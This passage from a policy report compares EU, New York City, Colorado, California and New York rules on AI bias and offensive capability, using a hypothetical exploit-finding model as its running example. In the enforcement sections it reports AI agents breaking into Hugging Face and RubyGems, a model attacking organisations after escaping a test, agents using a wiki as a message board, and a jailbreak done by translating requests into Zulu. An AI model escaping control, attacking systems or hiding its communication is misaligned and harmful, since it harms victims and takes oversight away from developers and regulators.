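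| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Union's regulation cites late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as problems. Without standards, a company might know that it must control bias but not know what proof a regulator would accept.

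For some products, the delay is longer than the table shows. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the same applies to new copies of the same model. If the hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its maker leaves the design alone, private employers could use it for years without these duties applying. Systems meant for public authorities, though, must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements, including a redesign that would reduce bias.

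The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. So applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027, although they may have rights under the GDPR.

Civil-society groups objected to reopening the Act before key parts of it had begun to apply. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, calls this deregulation presented as technical simplification. Some makers of systems for the listed uses can claim an exemption on the grounds that their product does not pose a significant risk. EDRi credits the negotiators with still requiring these makers to register their systems in a public database, but complains that the entries will contain less information than before.

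### Disclosure and labelling

Article 50 of the AI Act covers situations where people might not realise they are dealing with AI. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose this, with lighter rules for art and satire. A similar duty covers AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

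Older systems had until 2 December 2026, four extra months, to add the machine-readable marks. The delay did not apply to the other labelling duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on Article 50, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

A chatbot can comply with all of these rules and still try to change someone's opinions. Article 50 requires the provider to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but not that a customer has instructed it to argue for a particular policy. The stealth chatbot in the November experiment could have carried an accurate AI label.

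### New York City's bias audits

New York City has more experience than the EU in enforcing a rule on AI bias. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the kind of software that worried legislators. One AI interview program gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English competency after she answered every question in German. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused a tutoring company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled.

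New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). The ratio for women is 47 divided by 48, or about 0.98, so the two rates are nearly equal. The same tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for a ratio of 0.84.

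Auditors must also compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity combined, because averages can hide a problem. In the example, White men have the highest selection rate, at 52.2%. Black men have a rate of 42.0%, which gives them a ratio of about 0.81. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only Native American women fall below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of the 17 who applied, which gives them a ratio of 0.79.

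That last figure is also the least reliable. If the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group making up less than 2% of the data, and 17 people out of 2,571 is well below that. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the audit reveals least about people in the smallest groups.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the result might help a rejected candidate who sues under other laws. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not test for age discrimination, which the tutoring company allegedly committed through its software.

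### Do employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how a recruiter weighs a score, so they can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or is exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results had decided that the law did not apply to them.

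A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same ones and found at least 17 potential problems. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

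Enforcement may improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has more money and staff and a more aggressive approach, though this concerns the department's work in general. The penalties are still modest: up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. But each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use could cost about half a million dollars if the city pursued every day.

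### Colorado's retreat from preventing bias

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit went ahead. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

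The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and can ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give their business customers documentation, including the tool's known limitations.

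Colorado has largely replaced a duty to prevent bias with a duty to disclose and explain, though its older discrimination laws still apply and the new law divides fault between the tool's developer and the company using it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The legislature's budget for this assumes 0.4 of a full-time post. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, criticises the many exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue.

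Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Legislators have given discrimination a great deal of attention, as Frazier says, but as of December 2026 neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's apply yet, and New York City's law has barely been tested.

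### How the rules treat the hiring tool and the exploit-finding model

The imaginary hiring tool and general-purpose model fare very differently under these rules.

| Rule | Hiring tool | Exploit-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Lawful, unless it reads emotions in interviews | Lawful, since no ban covers hacking or weapons |
| EU high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 if the tool is new or redesigned | Do not apply unless someone adapts it for a listed use |
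| EU right to an explanation | Rejected applicants can ask for one | Irrelevant to an attack, which involves no decision about an applicant or borrower |
| EU labelling | Little effect, since it produces scores | Users must know that it is an AI, and its text must carry a mark |
| New York City | Annual bias audit and notices | No duty unless an employer screens candidates with it |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation and possible human review | Outside the law if its developer rules out consequential decisions |

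Most of these rules don't cover a general-purpose model until it is used for a task such as hiring. An employer that adapts one to rank CVs can become the "provider" of a high-risk system under the AI Act and take on a manufacturer's duties. The model's original developer can avoid having to help the employer by clearly prohibiting customers from turning the model into a high-risk system. Colorado similarly excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. In both places, the rules depend on whether the model is used to judge people, not on its offensive capabilities.

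The EU's labelling duties apply to the exploit-finding model, but they don't make its exploits less harmful. Someone who asks for attack code already knows that a machine is writing it, and a mail server will run the code whether or not it carries a hidden mark. Marks could help more with deception. If a criminal clones a finance director's voice to get a password, the victim's phone software might use the mark to detect that the voice is artificial. But the duty to disclose the deepfake falls on the criminal, because the criminal is the one using it.

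Passing a bias audit would not make a model safer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women ask it for working exploits and 60 in each group get one. The impact ratio is 1.00, a perfect score, even though the model has given exploits to 120 people. Explainability could increase the danger, because attack code is more useful to a beginner when it comes with a clear explanation of how each step works.

Bias testing has some relevance to attacks. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach got past that model's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. A test for uneven treatment of different languages might have caught the weakness. Some of the high-risk duties would also be useful if they applied to models that can write exploits. For example, the maker of a hiring tool must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and keep technical documentation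 for regulators. The AI Act instead puts such models under a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI.

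## What does the EU AI Act ask of models that could help an attacker?

The EU AI Act deals with offensive capabilities in its chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The chapter requires developers of the most capable models to test for large-scale dangers and reduce them. But its articles don't mention hacking or weapons, and set no limit on a model's capabilities. A voluntary code of practice names the dangers. Each company proposes its own limits, which the European Commission can challenge.

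### Which models count

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as the compliance guide *GPAI models* notes.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this compute threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The imaginary exploit-finding model, which took 3×10^25 FLOP, would pass the threshold about 12 days into its 35-day training run. But the two weeks would start before the run began, because the developer would have to plan for ten thousand chips over five weeks and so would already know that the model would pass the threshold.

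A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act's panel of outside experts can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, which needs only a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

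Designation would matter for a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP that wrote exploits as well as the one in the example. Because its training compute would be below the threshold that triggers a notification, the Commission might have to find out about it some other way.

### The four duties in Article 55

activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists the first three duties. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

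The fourth duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. Cybersecurity also helps prevent malicious use, which can begin with the theft of a model's weights.

Article 55 covers hacking and weapons through the definition of systemic risk. That definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes, includes foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security" that can spread at scale. Recital 110 adds detail, listing the development, design, acquisition and use of CBRN weapons and, for cyberattacks, "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's text of the recital also says that risk depends on how a company releases a model and whether users could remove its guardrails.

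Recitals impose no duties, so a company could argue for a narrower reading of Article 55, but it would struggle to explain why helping someone make a pathogen does not threaten public health. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists CBRN incidents and cyber offence among the risks that developers must address, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

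### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Signatories must always assess four risks (CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and must also look for others.

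The Code covers models that let more people carry out CBRN or cyber attacks, as well as models that make such attacks more damaging. Its examples of cyber offence include automatically finding flaws and writing exploits. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which is closer to election interference than to manipulative toys.

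The Code leaves each company to decide how much hacking or biological skill is too much. The company must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must then justify which tiers it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong.

Suppose the developer of the exploit-finding model sets three tiers for cyber offence. In the lowest, a model can find common flaws in software. In the middle, it can take over a small, weakly defended network unaided. In the highest, it can do the same to a well-defended network. The developer decides to sell a middle-tier model if it can monitor customers, and not to release a top-tier model at all. If the model completes AISI's "The Last Ones" simulation in 6 of 10 attempts but fails against better defences, it falls in the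 middle tier and can go on sale with monitoring. A more cautious developer might have decided against releasing a middle-tier model, and both could comply with the Code.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with the risk. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The company initially decides which risks are unacceptable, but the AI Office can check its reasoning because signatories must send the office their safety framework and a report on each model. The public may get only summaries of these documents.

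The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires signatories to assign four roles within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, because otherwise a safety team could be responsible for tests it has no means to run.

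### Who signed, and what signing changes

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced it would not sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant developers have signed.

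Article 55 binds every developer that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, whether or not it has signed the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies. A developer that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, only an official technical standard, not the Code, can create a legal presumption of compliance.

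These rewards are modest, but a company also gains little by refusing to sign. Meta still has to assess the same risks, and without the Code it has to persuade the AI Office that its approach is adequate.

### The exploit-finding model under these rules

If the model's developer has signed the Code, its duties run from the planning of the model to any attack that follows its release.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Where the duty comes from |
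|---|---|---|
| Planning the training run | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Act |
| Testing | Test for dangerous capabilities, usually with independent outside evaluators as well | Act; the Code adds the outsiders |
| Deciding on release | Compare the results with its own tiers and hold the model back if a risk is unacceptable | Code |
| Protecting the weights | Guard against outside hackers and dishonest staff | Act; the Code adds detail |
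| Going on sale | Give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards | Code |
| After a serious cybersecurity breach | Report it without undue delay, and normally within five days | Act; the Code adds the deadline |

The tests need to reflect what a determined attacker could get from the model. If the model refuses a plain request for an exploit but complies when the request is in Zulu, the developer can't count the refusal as adequate protection. Besides training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, the developer could limit its hacking capabilities to vetted customers, so that a hospital's security contractor could still use them.

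A developer that does all this can lawfully sell a model that writes working exploits. The Act therefore covers the system the critics worry about, but it regulates how the developer manages the danger and does not ban the capability. The new ban on systems that make intimate images is stricter, because it forbids selling such a system if its safeguards are inadequate.

### What the AI Office can do to a developer

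The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also request that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that a structured dialogue usually comes first, in which a developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

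The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can impose it for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million for any of these, but up to €700 million for social scoring or another banned practice. The maximum fine for neglecting the risk of bioweapons is therefore less than half the maximum for selling a social scoring system.

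The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how testing works. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same level of access as the developer's own staff. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the tests, which would make it harder for the developer to learn what the tests contain and prepare for them.

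The same regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Commission cannot use these measures against a model with dangerous capabilities if the developer appears to have followed the rules.

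### How the office has used its powers

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on voluntary talks, which it still calls its first choice. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

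By then, the AI Office had real incidents to deal with. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during a test. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

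In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said the company had filed an incident report, but would not say when. That same month, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this attack.

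Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Act's definition includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent breaks into a server but damages nothing, the incident may not meet this definition, even though the same skill could cause a disaster elsewhere. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches helps, but companies can still disagree about what is "serious".

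On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

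The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It has not fined either company or restricted a model over these incidents.

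### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach, because both happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that come from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg's sources accordingly think the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

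The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a product or uses it. Purely internal use is exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This may give the Commission another argument, which would be stronger if a company was already using the model in its own work than if it was only testing it.

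The outcome will affect more than these two cases, because developers test their most capable models in-house first. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, the duty to mitigate risks may apply too late to prevent an escape.

### Can the AI Office test offensive capability itself?

In June 2026 the Brussels think tank CEPS argued that the EU had the law it needed but lacked the means to apply it. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) called for an AI Office that could evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house without relying on developers' reports, and noted that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

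Access is now less of a problem. The Commission can demand it, and by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Expertise is harder to obtain. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August, and these companies make many models.

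The office can also call on outsiders. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts, some of whom specialise in cyber offence. The panel held a special meeting in October on models escaping control. The Commission can also appoint outside evaluators if they are independent of the developer. Testing hacking skill well takes more than having experts available, as AISI's work on its simulated networks shows.

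The AI Office can therefore probably get a competent test done with help from ENISA and contractors, but it probably could not test every important model itself. In November, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in an open letter. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Without that ability, the EU may not notice that a company has underestimated its model's skill until someone uses the model in an attack.

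### The Elcano stress test

*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, tested the Act against nine kinds of malicious use and found that it covers only one extensively.

| Coverage in the Act | Kinds of malicious use |
|---|---|
| None directly | Biological and chemical threats; AI agents that someone deliberately sets loose to do harm; autonomous weapons and military use; concentration of power |
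| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyber offence |
| Relatively extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

These results support Frazier's charge, since the Act is strongest on social scoring, predictive policing and face recognition. The institute also criticised the Act for not banning fake intimate images or AI-made child abuse material, but it wrote while the Omnibus was still a proposal, and both bans now apply.

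The institute thinks the imbalance is partly deliberate. Making bioweapons, running scams and attacking computers were crimes before AI, so EU lawmakers avoided regulating them twice. Other laws also fill some of the gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act covers some kinds of persuasion, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products. The institute argues that this arrangement makes sense within the EU, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get these other laws.

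Existing law can't fully explain the Act's priorities, though, because discrimination in hiring was also illegal before AI, and the Act still has detailed rules on biased hiring software. Prosecution also works less well for some crimes than for others, since a court can compensate a rejected job applicant but can't undo an epidemic. The institute concedes that the threat of prosecution deters people less when AI makes a crime easier. It adds that the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use, so a lone attacker at home has no duties under it.

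The institute's verdict of "no direct coverage" for biological and chemical threats is right about the Act's articles, which cover them only through general duties on risk management and incident reporting. But its analysis leaves out the Code of Practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, so they must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk for every model with systemic risk, set measurable tiers for that risk, and hold back any model whose risk is too high. These duties are more specific than anything the Act requires on fraud, which the institute counts as partly covered.

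The two ratings for offensive capabilities are also inconsistent. Cyber offence gets "partial" mainly because older EU laws make cyberattacks a crime, but making a biological weapon is a crime too. Article 55 and the Code treat cyber offence and biological weapons almost identically, so both should get the same rating, and "partial" is fairer.

The Act's protections are limited because a developer can refuse to sign the Code, companies choose their own tiers, and the duties apply only to general-purpose models that are powerful enough to qualify. The institute suggests using the Act's periodic reviews to close the gaps, for instance by adding to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Annex III classifies systems by their intended use, so this could work for chatbots designed to persuade. It would do little about bioweapons, because no company sells AI for making them.

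## What is required in the United States today?

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Two states, California and New York, have written binding rules that cover offensive capabilities. The federal government has worked mostly through executive orders and agreements with companies. The exception came in June 2026, when the government used export controls against two Anthropic models and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

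### What California's SB 53 is about

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to disclose how they deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so despite its name it differs from the disclosure laws that Frazier complains about. The legislature's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control".

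Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
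- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53 therefore does address offensive capabilities. None of its duties concern bias, discrimination or explaining individual decisions, so its priorities are the opposite of those Frazier attributes to legislatures.

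The law treats cyberattacks more narrowly than weapons. The weapons clause covers a model that gives expert help to a person making a pathogen, but the cyber clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. If a criminal gets a model to write ransomware, then picks the targets and launches the attack, the cyber clause probably doesn't apply even if the damage passes $1 billion, because a person was in charge throughout. It would apply if the criminal told an AI agent to extort money from hospitals and then left it alone for a week. The 2025 campaign in which Claude Code carried out intrusions for a suspected Chinese state group falls between these cases. If a similar campaign did enough damage, a court would have to decide how much oversight is "meaningful".

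The casualty and damage thresholds would also exclude a wave of attacks that killed 12 patients and cost hospitals $400 million. A fall in a victim's share price does not count towards the $1 billion in damage. The law also does not cover information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

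A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. Each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice. With every new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, though it can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

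The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use in-house. This gives the state some information about a dangerous model before any customer can use it.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish little more than a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A company with revenue of $400 million could train a model that excelled at hacking without having to publish anything about that skill, though it could not make false statements about the risk.

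All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, so a developer need not report that criminals have copied its best hacking model until someone is killed or injured. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a late amendment limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

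Under this definition, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the company could easily dispute.

### What California can do to a developer

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut this from $10 million, according to the California Legislature analysis. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for neglecting similar risks is 3%. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would apparently face no penalty under this law.

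A large developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, which makes some voluntary commitments enforceable. For example, if a company promised to withhold any model that gave novices expert help with pathogens and then released such a model, the attorney general could sue. But the company can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and a cautious lawyer might advise against making such a specific promise at all.

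SB 53 gives no official the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, and developers don't need anyone's approval to release one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The state will also struggle to spot violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. These employees may be the state's best source of information, because the state has no right to test a model itself.

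### The exploit-finding model falls below the threshold

The hypothetical general-purpose model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, less than a third of the threshold in California's SB 53. The law therefore requires nothing for this model, even though the model can write working exploits. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the model is well above it, so the EU's rules apply.

To reach California's threshold on the same ten thousand chips, the developer would have to train for about 116 days instead of 35. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the model could cross the threshold after release if the developer kept fine-tuning it for another 81 days or so. Until then, even a developer that must follow SB 53 for its larger models would have no duty to report an incident involving this one, though the law encourages it to.

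The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year afterwards, but only the legislature can change them.

If training the model had taken 1.2×10^26 FLOP and its maker had revenue of $2 billion, SB 53 would apply in full. The company would have to publish its framework and a summary of its test results. It could then sell the model with its ability to produce exploits intact, as long as it had followed its own framework.

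### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced most of the original text with language from California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk, so New York's cyber clause has the same gaps as California's.

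| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | $500 million or more |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
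| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to block a model | No | No |

The new office could be the most important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can make rules to implement the act "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks. The department could use this power, for example, to specify what a risk assessment summary must contain. It also has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity.

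Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must help pay for the office. The filing works more like a business registration than a licence. The statement lists names, addresses, certain owners and contact people, but nothing about what the model can do. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

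The original RAISE Act was tougher, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047 contained a similar ban. Legislators in both states were willing to forbid the release of some dangerous models, but the final laws require disclosure instead.

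### California's laws on independent auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide what organisations must do to qualify. The companies they assess can pay them, but the payment must not depend on the result.

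SB 813 expressly rules out any requirement for developers to hire an assessor (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier draft would have made assessors explain how they would deal with cybersecurity, CBRN threats and malign persuasion, and would have helped developers of certified models defend themselves in court. The final version drops both provisions. A completed audit is still relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

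The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers, and they must avoid conflicts of interest, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these audits as checks of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For SB 53, an auditor might confirm that a developer ran the hacking tests it promised in its framework, without checking whether the tests were any good.

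A California Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would have required large frontier developers to undergo annual audits. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give a young industry time to grow. The legislature removed it, and the 2026 laws regulate the auditors but do not restore the requirement.

### Washington's order against state laws

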